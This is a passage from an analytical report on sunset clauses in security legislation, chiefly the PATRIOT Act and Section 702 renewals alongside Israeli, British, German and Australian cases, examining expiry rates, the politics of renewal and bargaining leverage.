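|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli temporary laws, March 2016 | No longer in force, on Bar-Siman-Tov's check | 53 of 68 | 78% |
| The same laws | Not listed as current in the national database | 45 of 68 | 66% |
| U.S. national emergencies, early 2019 | No longer in force, for any reason | 27 of 58 | 47% |
| PATRIOT Act provisions | Lapsed at the first deadline | 0 of 16 | 0% |
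| The same provisions | Lapsed by 2020 | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| British terrorism powers since 1974 | Original temporary power no longer in force | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| The same powers | Lasting expiry, with no equivalent | 2 of 7 | 29% |

The expiry rate for the 68 Israeli laws would also be lower under the stricter standard, because at least the national service programme continued under a permanent law. How much lower depends on how many of the other 52 laws that ended were replaced in the same way.

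The date of the count also affects the result. Counting a recent law as a survivor before it reaches its first deadline makes expiry look rarer than it is. A law that lapsed recently may also be revived, as happened in Canada and Israel. It would be fairer to compare laws at the same age, such as ten years after they passed, and to check several years after each lapse whether the law has been revived.

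Well-known cases also give a distorted picture. Each renewal of a controversial power brings another debate, more votes and often another court case, so the powers that survive attract more research than those that end quietly. Few people have had reason to write about the two temporary laws on tourist accommodation that the Knesset passed in 1958 for Israel's tenth anniversary celebrations.

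## Whether an expiry date helps pass powers that would otherwise fail

An expiry date may persuade legislators to pass a power that they would have rejected or weakened as a permanent law. If so, some of the powers that later expired would never have existed without the clause. Counts of expired laws don't show this possible drawback of sunset clauses.

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman 2013) argues against sunset clauses because they help such powers pass. When the government asks for harsh new powers after an attack, legislators who worry about civil liberties insist on an expiry date. They then accept powers they would otherwise have resisted, because they expect to correct any mistakes once the crisis has passed. But the legislature does not seriously reassess the law when the deadline comes, so these legislators have helped to entrench the mistakes they wanted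 to prevent. Blackbourn and McGarrity similarly describe the expiry date in Australia's 2003 law as the political "spoonful of sugar" that made ASIO's powers palatable to the opposition.

Berman's argument depends on two claims, that an expiry date wins votes for harsher powers and that legislatures fail to correct those powers later. She blames the failure on wrong assumptions about how conditions will have changed by the deadline, and on the president's outsized influence over counter-terrorism policy. Her claim that legislatures fail to correct the powers fits most renewals of the PATRIOT Act, but it fits temporary laws in general less well, since most of the Israeli ones that Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied had expired. Her claim that an expiry date wins votes is harder to check, because legislators rarely vote on both a temporary and a permanent version of the same bill.

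Her conclusion also depends on what would have happened without an expiry date. If the legislature would have passed the same powers permanently, the date did no harm, even if every later renewal was automatic. If it would have passed narrower powers, or none, the date made the law harsher. Some governments can also act without the legislature, as in Israel, where ministers can issue emergency regulations without a Knesset vote. *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) calls temporary laws "the lesser evil" in a crisis. According to Kotler Hadari, Israel's High Court preferred a temporary law to emergency regulations as the basis for tracking citizens' phones during the pandemic.

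### How temporary laws win support in the Knesset

The most direct evidence that expiry dates win votes comes from the minutes of Knesset debates. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that he and his colleagues had found members who openly said they would support a law if it were temporary but oppose it if it were permanent. He describes a "psychological effect" in which members feel that a short-lived law does less damage and expect to vote on it again within a year or two. Some participants in the debates did not realize that a temporary law has the same force as any other.

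These statements are good evidence of how members justified their votes, but weaker evidence of how they would have voted without an expiry date, since a member who has already decided to support the government may mention the time limit as an excuse.

Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that governments used temporary laws to overcome objections in parliament and among ministers, and to avoid scrutiny from the public, the press and the courts. They distinguish these political uses from cases in which the policy or the circumstances call for a temporary law. They argue that winning agreement is not by itself a legitimate reason to make a law temporary.

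A time limit can help a law in court because Israeli judges ask whether a law restricts rights more than its purpose justifies, and a restriction that lasts a year looks smaller than a permanent one. Yaniv Roznai, a constitutional scholar, told Kotler Hadari that Knesset members had learned this and passed problematic laws as temporary ones to make them easier to accept. Bar-Siman-Tov replies that some injuries outlast the law, as they would if a two-month law allowed the state to cut off thieves' hands.

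Some support for temporary laws is unrelated to civil liberties. Mickey Rosenthal, a former Labor member, said such laws were easier to pass because the finance ministry dislikes long-term commitments.

### Passage rates

Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit also found that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses become law significantly more often than government bills in general. The difference is consistent with Berman's claim, but it could have other causes. A bill to extend an existing temporary law is usually temporary too, and such bills often meet little opposition. Committees also add some expiry dates late in the process, so bills that fail early never receive those dates. Both patterns would raise the passage rate of temporary bills even if no legislator voted for a bill because of its expiry date.

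As part of a study of the pandemic, *Temporary COVID laws* (2025) compares how often and how quickly temporary and permanent laws passed in Israel. Speed is especially hard to interpret in that period, because the Knesset had reason to rush bills about the virus whether or not they had an expiry date.

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tried to isolate the effect of a sunset clause on a bill's chance of passing in the U.S. Congress of 2007 and 2008. Sponsors may add an expiry date because a bill looks likely to fail, which would make expiry dates seem less helpful than they are. To correct for this, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children a legislator had, assuming that it affects whether the legislator includes an expiry date but does not otherwise affect the bill's chances. They estimated that a sunset clause raises the chance of passage by sixty percent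 on average, and by about twenty percent for the bills that actually had one.

The method works only if family size has no other connection with success in Congress. That is doubtful, because legislators with many children may also differ in age, religion or party. The larger estimate is hard to believe if it means percentage points. Only about one in 25 bills introduced in that Congress became law, so sponsors would have been ignoring an easy way to pass most of the rest. The twenty percent estimate is more plausible, and more relevant because it concerns bills whose sponsors chose an expiry date.

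Most legislation that Congress considers has little to do with security, and some reasons for making laws temporary don't apply to security powers. For example, *Lasting Legislation*, an article on American tax law, explains that an expiry date lowers the official cost of a tax cut, which makes the tax cut harder to challenge under budget rules.

An expiry date could help a security law pass by making compromise between parties easier. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, suggest that sunset clauses affect whether lawmakers reach the compromises a bill needs. Each party can accept a temporary law if it expects to be in a stronger position when the law is due to expire.

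### Do people see temporary measures as milder?

Researchers cannot observe how a parliament would have voted on a different version of a law, but they can show different versions of a policy to different people. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments that did this with Jewish Israelis in 2016. Respondents read a proposal to let the Israel Security Agency use physical measures to get information from Jewish citizens in terrorism interrogations, then decided whether to approve it.

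| How respondents saw the new policy | Approved it permanently | Approved it temporarily |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: one version each | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| Second experiment: one version each | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Third experiment: all options together | 17.5% | 43.8% |

In the first experiment, the difference of about five points could have been chance. Only about 60 people judged the permanent version of the new policy, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten points. The second experiment, with about 200 people in each group, found almost no difference. People who saw a temporary policy on its own apparently did not think of it as a concession.

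The third experiment asked 395 people to reject the policy, approve it permanently or approve it for one of three limited terms. More people chose a limited term than either alternative, and 38.7% rejected the policy. Motsenok and colleagues conclude that a temporary measure gains support as a compromise when people can compare it with the extremes.

The figures also suggest that most people who chose a temporary version of the policy would have accepted a permanent one. When people saw only the permanent version, a little over half approved it and about 46% rejected it. When temporary options were available, approval of the permanent version fell by more than 35 points, while rejection fell by only about seven. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment. If it holds, the temporary option mostly limited a policy that these people would have approved without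 an expiry date, at least until the first renewal.

The second experiment tested opponents more directly. Of the 91 people who rejected the policy with no time limit, about ten (11.2%) then accepted it for six months. They were about five percent of everyone who saw that version, enough to change the result of a close vote. Motsenok and colleagues point out that a shift of 11% of the votes could decide a controversial question, but the 11% in this experiment is a share of the opponents, not of all participants.

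The time limit also lost the support of more than a quarter of the people who had approved the policy without one, so total support for the six-month version was only 43.2%. In a parliament, this loss would probably be smaller, because members who want a permanent power usually prefer a temporary one to nothing.

The range of terms offered affected respondents' choices more than the length of each term. When one year was the shortest term listed, 32.5% chose it, but only 12.6% did when six months was also listed. Many respondents seem to have picked the most cautious form of approval available, whatever its length. A government could exploit this by presenting a fairly long term as the shortest reasonable one.

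The experiments are also relevant to the second half of Berman's argument. Approval was 74.8% when the policy was already in force, compared with 59.2% when it was new.

Surveys about phone tracking during the COVID-19 pandemic found that people valued an expiry date. The British study *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people accepted a mild tracking policy only 5 to 10 percent more often than a severe one, while adding a sunset clause had a relatively large effect. *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* found that 62% to 70% of respondents accepted tracking at first, and that acceptance of one type rose as high as 87% with a sunset clause and other privacy options.

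A Taiwanese survey, *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan*, found a similar increase, but under its sunset clause the authorities would delete the data after six months. That is a stronger promise than an expiry date in a statute, which the legislature can postpone.

None of these respondents were legislators. Motsenok and colleagues cite research in which professional decision-makers showed the same biases as other people, so legislators may well also see an expiry date as a compromise. But legislators also follow party instructions, answer to voters and bargain over the text. An expiry date could matter more to them because they can demand one in return for their votes.

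### Laws that might have passed anyway

Lauenroth objects that Berman mistakes correlation for causation. In his view, a terrorist attack leads Congress to overreact, and Congress sometimes adds an expiry date because it suspects it is overreacting. Broad powers and sunset clauses would then appear together even if the clauses had no effect on how broad the powers were. He points to the 2001 and 2002 authorizations for the use of military force, which he considers badly designed even though neither had an expiry date.

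The two authorizations show that Congress can overreach without a sunset clause, but a clause could still contribute to overreach in other cases, so both examples are consistent with Berman's argument. Her claim is most plausible for bills with less support than these two had. The 2001 authorization passed by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate, so its sponsors didn't need to offer a time limit to win votes.

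The PATRIOT Act also had votes to spare. Defeating it in the House would have required at least 146 of its 357 supporters to change sides, and the expiry date alone is very unlikely to have persuaded so many. But the final count is weak evidence about the bargaining before it. Without an expiry date as a compromise, critics might have held out for narrower powers, and the House might then have passed a milder act by a similar margin.

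The harshest powers in the PATRIOT Act were often permanent, though they should have been the temporary ones if Congress had traded expiry dates for harsh powers. CDT's *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), a digital rights group's guide to the clause, counts more than 150 provisions in the act, 16 of them temporary. It describes some of the temporary provisions as uncontroversial and some of the permanent ones as among the most disputed. Cole (2005) told the Senate that the worst provisions for civil liberties were those on immigration and on material support for terrorist organizations. None of these provisions had an expiry date.

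This makes it unlikely that members carefully traded their support for expiry dates one provision at a time. The 16 expiry dates may instead have reassured members about the act as a whole, and so helped to pass permanent powers that the sunset clause did not cover, which would be worse for civil liberties.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare bills with and without expiry dates on the same subject, with similar powers, timing and government majorities. Researchers would have to include bills that failed, record when each expiry date entered the text, and compare the powers in the final versions, since an expiry date could lead to a harsher law without affecting whether it passes.

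Close votes on amendments offer one way to test whether expiry dates win support for a bill. When a legislature narrowly rejects an amendment to add an expiry date, researchers can count how many of the amendment's supporters then vote against the bill. They can compare these members with similar members in cases where such an amendment narrowly passed. If expiry dates win votes, support for the bill should be clearly higher where the amendment passed.

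Two Senate votes in October 2001 allow a rough comparison. On 11 October the Senate passed its own bill, which had no expiry date, by 96 votes to 1. Two weeks later it passed the final act, which included an expiry date, by 98 to 1. The clause made no visible difference to the senators' votes.

The expiry date may have mattered more in the House. The Judiciary Committee unanimously backed a bill with narrower powers and a two-year limit, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's. The replacement kept a time limit but dropped some of the committee's other restrictions. The time limit may have made the replacement easier for members to accept, although the pressure to act within weeks of the attacks could explain their votes equally well.

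## Why legislatures usually renew security powers

Legislators who accept a harsh power because it is temporary rely on a later vote to end or correct it. But the US Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act powers and Section 702 sixteen times between December 2005 and April 2026, and twelve of those renewals changed only the expiry date. Germany, Australia and Britain have also kept powers that officials rarely or never used.

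### Blame for an attack

If a power lapses and an attack follows, voters can look up who voted against renewal. The harm from keeping a power nobody needs is small for each person and spread across many, most of whom never learn that officials collected their records. The political scientists Bendix and Quirk (2015) reviewed five years of congressional debate on the PATRIOT Act and described the dangers of attacks as "obvious and salient" and those of surveillance as "speculative and invisible".

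Suppose a legislator thinks a security power is probably useless. She estimates a 5% chance of a serious attack before the next election, $1 billion in damage if it happens, and a 10% chance that the power would prevent it. The power's expected benefit to the public is then $5 million (5% × 10% × $1 billion). If ten million people each lose privacy worth $2, the total loss is $20 million. The legislature should therefore let the power expire, but she might still vote to renew it.

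A hypothetical legislator deciding whether to renew a surveillance power also considers the risk to her own seat. She thinks that if she votes no and an attack follows, her chance of losing her seat will rise by 40 percentage points. With a 5% chance of an attack, voting no raises her chance of losing by 2 points on average. Voting yes annoys the few voters who care about surveillance and raises it by half a point, so she votes yes.

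The second calculation does not use the one-in-ten chance that the power works. The legislator would vote the same way even if she knew the power was useless, as long as voters could not tell. She would switch if she thought the chance of an attack was below 1.25%, or if a scandal raised the political damage from a yes vote above 2 points. A no vote is also safer when everyone expects the renewal to pass, because the power will stay in force and nobody can blame a later attack on its expiry. That may be one reason Labour could oppose the Prevention of Terrorism Acts for more than a decade while out of government.

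Experiments support the assumption that people assign blame without much regard to how likely an attack was. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) asked 111 students how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various attacks and, later, how likely each attack was. The students thought terrorists were more likely to use a truck bomb than a hijacked airliner (4.7 against 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10), but they would have blamed the government more for failing to prevent the airliner attack (3.5 against 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6).

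Another experiment tested members of a professional society for decision analysis, who are trained to weigh probabilities. Their budget priorities still correlated much more strongly with blame (0.63 on average) than with likelihood (0.23).

In the last experiment, some participants saw a ranking of twelve attacks by likelihood, supposedly from experts. People setting budget priorities took the ranking into account, but people assigning blame did not. A legislator who had correctly said that an attack was unlikely could therefore expect little credit. The groups had only about 18 people each, and the questions concerned blame for "the government" after imaginary attacks. Nobody tested whether people blame an individual legislator more when a power has expired.

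Politicians act as if blame for a lapse matters. In December 2005 President Bush threatened to veto a three-month extension of the PATRIOT Act powers, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accused his administration of "hoping to blame the Senate when they lapse". In June 2026 the Republican senators Cotton and Grassley blamed the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, for "marching Democrat Senators over a cliff" on Section 702. Tech Policy Press' *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* objects that the senators' proposal had little Democratic support.

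The threat of blame does not always persuade legislators to renew security powers. First Branch Forecast's *Sunsetting the Politics of Terror* (2015) called the PATRIOT Act lapse of that June "a repudiation of the politics of terror". That lapse is weak evidence, because Congress restored the powers within two days. The lapses of 2020 and 2026 are stronger evidence, but in both cases legislators had some protection from blame. In 2020 both chambers had voted for a renewal, so each could blame the other or the president. In 2026 Democrats could blame Trump's choice of Pulte, and collection continued despite the lapse.

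### Who holds the evidence

According to FindLaw's *The Important But Flawed USA Patriot Act*, the commission that investigated the 11 September attacks recommended letting each temporary power expire unless the president could show that the power materially improved security and had adequate supervision. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security supplied mainly anecdotes as evidence.

The Center for Democracy and Technology had warned that Congress as a whole would have "little basis" for judging the powers when they came up for renewal. The public learned only how many FISA requests the government made and how many the court granted, while the intelligence committees received a fuller report in secret.

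The renewals of 2009 to 2011 show that a legislature can be poorly informed even when the executive offers information. The Obama administration wrote a five-page letter explaining the bulk collection of telephone records and asked the intelligence committees to show it to every member. In 2011 the Senate committee did so, but the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, withheld it from many Republicans, especially new members. Bendix and Quirk suggest he may have feared that they would vote against the extension.

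Members who knew about the programme could not describe it in public. Senator Russ Feingold said section 215 "has been misused" but that he could not elaborate. Rogers and another committee chairman told the House that the orders only gave investigators the same records as an ordinary grand jury subpoena. Opponents could not refute this without revealing secrets.

After Snowden's disclosures, Senator Dianne Feinstein said that NSA surveillance had interrupted 54 "terrorist events". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that only 12 of the 54 cases involved American records. It could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme made a concrete difference to an investigation. The board reported in 2014, three years after Congress renewed section 215 without changes.

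Congress was also responsible. Most members did not attend the secret briefings. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had helped write the PATRIOT Act and pushed to make the powers permanent, said he had attended none. Berman also blames Congress for failing to ask for information about whether the policies worked. In *A Congressional Perspective on the PATRIOT Act Extenders*, Dan Lungren, a Republican congressman, defended the renewals, arguing that the powers required court approval and that Congress supervised them closely. But the court had approved the telephone programme in secret, and committee members could not supervise the powers closely without attending the briefings.

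A similar dispute arose in 2026. On 17 March the FISA court approved another year of collection under Section 702. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes press reports that the court also objected to filters that let analysts find Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. On 25 March an official fact sheet listed the FBI's compliance rate in its searches for Americans as 98.9% and did not mention the ruling.

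The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of it. It had published neither by 27 October, when it was asking Congress to renew the section. Senators Wyden and Schiff accused the administration of keeping Congress "in the dark" to get the renewal. The Justice Department had reportedly appealed against the ruling, which may explain part of the delay.

Better information might not change the votes. Australia's Monitor read every file on ASIO's questioning warrants, yet Parliament adopted only one of the six limits he proposed. Kysar (2011), writing mainly about tax, finds that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information even in that field, where far less is secret.

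### Late bills and fixed texts

When legislators vote on a renewal close to the expiry date, those who want changes may have to choose between renewing the power unchanged and letting it expire. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* reports that in 2010 a one-year extension reached President Obama three days before the deadline.

Party leaders can use an approaching expiry date to keep amendments out. In 2011 House leaders held no hearings on extending the PATRIOT Act powers and restricted the floor debate. In the Senate, the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, filled the available amendment slots himself. This blocked proposals to raise the standard for business records orders and to declassify the telephone programme.

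Leaders can also put a renewal inside a larger bill, as supporters of Section 702 tried to do with the defence bill in late 2026. Four of the twelve unchanged American renewals were part of a defence or spending act, while all four renewals that included reforms were separate acts. This does not prove that attaching a renewal to a larger bill prevents reform, since leaders often do so because they have failed to agree on changes.

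The count of unchanged renewals also makes Congress look more passive than it was. Nine of the twelve lasted less than four months, and because some ran back to back, they make up seven separate periods of delay. Three of these periods ended in a renewal with reforms, two in a longer unchanged renewal and two in a lapse. A short extension can give negotiators time to agree on changes, but it can also let leaders put off the argument.

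Tying a renewal to another measure can delay it, as happened with the House's ban on a digital dollar in April 2026. By that autumn, Trump was refusing to support a renewal without his elections bill.

British governments need such methods less because a continuation order already has a fixed text. Parliamentary procedure often limits the debate to 90 minutes, according to Molloy and colleagues, and in 2016 the full Commons renewed the TPIM powers without debate. The civil liberties group JUSTICE described the yearly debates on detention without trial and control orders as "rushed affairs".

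A fixed text mainly helps governments that have a majority. In 2007, Canada's minority government could not offer the opposition any changes, and it lost the renewal vote.

Thorough reviews take time that legislators may prefer to spend on something else. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which twelve American states had given up their sunset reviews of agencies. The reasons included the time and money the reviews took, heavy lobbying, and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

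### How a power becomes routine

Once a power is in use, agencies train staff for it, companies build systems to comply with it, and lawyers rely on earlier approvals when they ask for new ones. Ending the power then disrupts existing work, which was not a concern when the legislature first considered the power.

Direct evidence about staff and contracts is scarce, but the telephone programme illustrates how legal practice can grow around a power. In 2004 a FISA court judge allowed the bulk collection of email records because all of them might be relevant to a terrorism case. Two years later the government cited that decision when it asked for telephone records, and another judge agreed with little further explanation. The court did not issue a full legal justification for the telephone programme until 2013.

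People also get used to security powers. In the Israeli experiments by Motsenok and colleagues, approval of harsh interrogation methods was about 16 points higher when the policy was already in force than when it was new. Jaffer, who urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to renew the PATRIOT Act powers, testified that the roving wiretap and lone wolf powers had perhaps been controversial once but now caused "fairly limited concern". Both powers lapsed in March 2020 anyway, because they were in the same bill as section 215.

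Section 702 became more controversial with time. Baker (2026), who defends the programme, told the Senate in January that its renewal votes were "increasingly precarious". Snowden's disclosures and the FBI's improper searches gave people reasons to object that they did not have in 2008. Legislatures are probably most likely to renew a power out of habit when the public hears little about it.

With a carry-over clause, legislators can let a power lapse with less disruption to work already under way, but the lapse also achieves less. Michael Davidson, a former lawyer for the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that under the PATRIOT Act's clause "no investigation should be different the day after the sunset" (Lawfare's *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions*).

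### Threats without a clear end

An expiry date is supposed to fall after the crisis has passed, but terrorist groups seldom surrender, so the end of the crisis is hard to identify. Years without an attack do not settle whether a power is still necessary, because opponents can argue that the danger has gone and supporters that the power is working.

A new threat may also appear before the deadline. In November 2014, senators blocked the bill to end bulk collection, citing mainly the rise of Islamic State. Senator Susan Collins asked why Congress would weaken the intelligence agencies when the threats had "never been greater". According to Bendix and Quirk, these senators offered no evidence that the telephone programme helped investigators.

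Even a visible end may not be enough. After the Good Friday Agreement, Parliament still made most of the Prevention of Terrorism powers permanent.

Most of Britain's temporary pandemic provisions ended much sooner than security powers usually do. Officials published infection figures every day, so ministers could point to an improvement. But lockdowns affected almost everyone, which made unnecessary restrictions much harder to defend than surveillance that few people notice. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the visible end of the emergency and how much to public annoyance.

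### How strong the evidence is

Fear of blame, poor information and lack of time can all lead legislators to vote for renewal, so the record of renewals cannot show how much each contributed. Some of the explanations also have much better evidence than others.

| Explanation | Systematic evidence | Single cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Experiments by McGraw and colleagues, none with legislators | Disputes over the deadlines of 2005 and 2026 |
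| Control of evidence | Bendix and Quirk's review of debates on one American law | Unpublished court ruling of March 2026 |
| Lack of time | Sixteen American renewals, with no comparison group | Debates in Britain; the Canadian vote of 2007 |
| Adaptation | Israeli experiment on approval of existing policies | Court approval of the telephone programme |
| No clear end to the threat | Little or none | Northern Ireland; Islamic State in 2014 |

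### Do powers only ever grow?

Some civil libertarians argue that emergency powers work like a ratchet, because the executive gains powers in each emergency and keeps some of them afterwards.

*Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule 2003), an article on how far courts should defer to the executive, rejects this theory. Posner and Vermeule argue that it lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but keep them from falling, and that it underestimates how rational the people who consent to the changes are. They attribute the long growth of executive power mainly to technological and demographic change, and note that individual rights may have grown as well.

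Posner and Vermeule argued in a later reply to a critic that people who support tougher policies after an attack may have learned that security is worth more than they thought. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

The pressures towards renewal provide much of the missing mechanism, because they make a power harder to remove than to grant. The objection about rationality is also weaker for the PATRIOT Act. House members foresaw that the powers might outlast the crisis and insisted on an expiry date for that reason. If Berman's paradox is right, they were wrong to expect so much from the date. Legislators may grant a power because they have learned from an attack, but that cannot explain why they renewed section 215 in 2011 without knowing how the government used it.

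Still, security powers sometimes shrink. Britain gave up exclusion orders and 28-day detention, Canada repealed investigative hearings, and Australia abolished ASIO's detention warrants. In the United States, the lapse of section 215 returned the law on business records to its 1998 wording for new investigations.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the theory, in which powers can shrink but often remain broader than they were originally. When Britain's 28-day limit on detention before charge expired in 2011, it returned to 14 days, still twice the limit before 2003.

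## When an expiry date produces reform

Most renewals of security powers change only the expiry date, but some also narrow the power. Supporters of sunset clauses argue that the deadline makes these reforms possible, because a president or minister who needs a renewal has to accept conditions. If they are right, an expiry date can help limit a power even if legislators always renew it.

The argument over expiry dates goes back at least to 1789, when the first U.S. Congress debated whether its law on import duties should have one. Some members thought a date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) reports Elbridge Gerry's reply that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an expiry date won.

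### The case for leverage

Gersen notes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. A permanent law requires most of the legislature's effort when it is passed, while a temporary law moves some of that effort to the year it expires. Legislators who pass a temporary law also set part of a later legislature's agenda. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs.

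When a temporary law reaches its expiry date, later legislators can rewrite it. Its original supporters therefore run a greater risk that their successors will change the law, but a smaller risk that officials will gradually change the policy themselves. For this reason, Gersen expects Congress to pass more temporary laws when the president belongs to the other party.

He does not claim that deadlines usually bring reform. Congress extensively revised the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste when renewing it in 1986, but it has extended other programmes by changing only the expiry date. Kysar is more sceptical and argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers more flexibility.

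Lauenroth infers that Congress might not have enacted the privacy safeguards in the Section 702 renewals as a separate bill, because it could not have overridden a veto. He points out that the January 2018 renewal passed by 256 votes to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate, and the April 2024 renewal by 273 to 147 and 60 to 34. All four majorities were slightly below the two thirds needed for an override.

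These votes are weak evidence because they do not measure support for the safeguards. Some members opposed the renewals because they wanted stronger limits, but would probably have supported a separate bill with weaker ones. It is also unclear whether a president would have vetoed such a bill. One of the main safeguards of 2024 wrote the FBI's own approval rules into law, so President Biden had little reason to object to it.

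Lauenroth's example of the 2002 authorization for the Iraq war is more persuasive. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal it, with Biden's support, but the Senate never voted on the bill. If the authorization had been due to expire that year, 268 House votes against renewal would have ended it without any action by the Senate. But some of those 268 members might have voted differently if their votes alone could have ended the authorization.

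His example of the 2001 authorization poses a problem for his argument. He imagines it expiring in 2014, as the United States began air strikes against Islamic State, and says that letting it lapse might have been "politically disastrous". He thinks this pressure would have produced an updated law. But if Congress could not let it lapse, President Obama could have refused any restrictions he disliked.

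### A model of the bargaining

Economists analyse this kind of bargaining with the agenda-setter model from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). One side makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect. The more the voters dislike the fallback, the more the proposer can demand.

In a hypothetical example, surveillance power is measured from 0 to 10, and the current law is at 8. The legislator with the deciding vote wants 5, and the president wants 9. Each prefers the option closer to their own number, and Congress lacks the votes to override a veto.

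Suppose a permanent law sits at 8 on a policy scale and the president prefers 9. Reformers can pass a bill that would move the law to 5, but the president vetoes it because 8 is closer to 9, so the law stays at 8.

Now suppose the law is about to expire, which would reduce the power to 0. The president's allies write the renewal bill, and the legislator can only vote yes or no. A bill at 9 is four points from her preferred 5, while a lapse is five points away, so she votes for the bill. The expiry date therefore leaves the president with more power than he had under the permanent law.

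The result changes if older laws would leave the power at 4 after a lapse. That is only one point from what the legislator wants, so she accepts at most 6. The president prefers 6 to 4, so his allies write a bill at 6.

If reformers write the bill, they can set it at 5 whether the fallback is 4 or 0. The president signs it because 5 is closer to 9 than either fallback is.

| What happens without a new bill | President's allies write the bill | Reformers write the bill |
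|---|---|---|
| Law is permanent and stays at 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Law expires and the power falls to 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Law expires and the power falls to 4 | 6 | 5 |

An expiry date therefore gives leverage to whoever writes the bill. The amount of leverage depends on the fallback, meaning the law that applies if the power expires. If the president's allies write the bill and the fallback is 2, they can keep the power at 8. If the fallback is below 2, they can widen the power, and if it is between 2 and 8, they have to narrow it.

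Fear of blame has the same effect as a worse fallback. Suppose the legislator counts the political risk of a lapse as an extra loss of two points. With a fallback of 4, she then loses three points from a lapse instead of one, so she accepts a bill at 8 and there is no reform.

The reformers' success also depends on their bill being the last one before the deadline. If the president expects the legislator to accept a bill from the president's allies after a veto, he will veto the reformers' bill at 5. A short extension weakens both sides' leverage, because it keeps the law at 8 while they negotiate.

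School budget votes in Oregon provided a real-world test of how much the fallback matters. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed tax levy, its spending limit often fell to zero or nearly zero. From 1987 to 1990, the district could at least keep the previous year's budget. *The twilight of the setter* finds that this guarantee sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote. Voters deciding on a school budget are in a different position from legislators, but the result supports the model's main prediction.

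The single legislator in the example stands for several people. In *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, Oh (2015) identifies the most important as the president, the median member of the House majority and the sixtieth senator, whose vote is needed to close debate. His main conclusion is that renewal depends on whether these people can accept the underlying permanent law, not on the temporary policy itself. In the example, once the law is due to expire, the legislator compares each bill with the fallback, so the current law's position at 8 no longer affects her choice.

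Oh also treats expiry as a form of gridlock, which fits the lapse of the PATRIOT Act powers in 2020. The House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a replacement, and some of them found the older law tolerable enough to stop negotiating. In 2026, the carry-over clause for Section 702 made refusing a renewal less risky for Democrats, who could also expect to write the next bill themselves.

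In Canada's 2007 vote, the government could not adjust its own proposal. In the terms of the example, many Liberals might have accepted a bill at 6, but the government could offer only an extension at 8.

### Renewals that changed the powers

In the United States, Germany and Australia, at least ten renewals of the powers in question made substantial changes to them.

| Renewal | How it narrowed the power | How it widened the power | What came before it |
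|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act, 2006 | Stricter rules for business records and roving wiretaps | No major widening, but 14 provisions became permanent | Report on wiretaps without court orders |
| PATRIOT Act, 2015 | End of bulk collection under section 215 | No major widening | Snowden's disclosures; appeals court ruling |
| Section 702, 2018 | Rules for searches; limits on "abouts" collection | No major widening | Snowden's disclosures; NSA compliance problems |
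| Section 702, 2024 | Stricter approval of FBI searches | More companies covered; new uses | Disclosure of improper FBI searches |
| Germany, 2007 | Little | Domestic extremism covered; lower threshold for connection data | Official evaluation |
| Germany, 2011 | Two powers dropped; higher thresholds | Central searches for flights and bank accounts | Evaluation; liberals in government |
| Australia, 2006 | Some new safeguards | No major widening, but a ten-year term | Committee review |
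| Australia, 2014 | One minor limit | Warrants easier to obtain | Monitor's report; rise of Islamic State |
| Australia, 2020 | Detention abolished | Questioning about espionage; lower minimum age | Two reviews against detention |
| Australia, 2026 | Some new safeguards | Four new subjects for questioning | Committee review |

Six of the ten renewals widened the powers substantially, and five of those six were in Germany and Australia. This fits the model's prediction about who writes the bill, since governments there usually write the security bills and can often count on a majority to pass them. But these governments could also have widened the powers between deadlines, as Canada's did in 2015, so the expiry date may have given them a convenient occasion rather than leverage.

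The 2024 renewal of Section 702, an American surveillance law, fits the leverage explanation better. Senators who disliked the bill's wider definition of a communications service provider had to vote around midnight on the last day. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the House and prolonged the lapse in the law.

The German reform of 2011 shows how a deadline can help a smaller party. The Free Democrats could not have repealed the powers alone, but the government needed their votes to extend them. They used this to win back safeguards, while their partners obtained the new central searches.

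### Scandals, court rulings and deadlines

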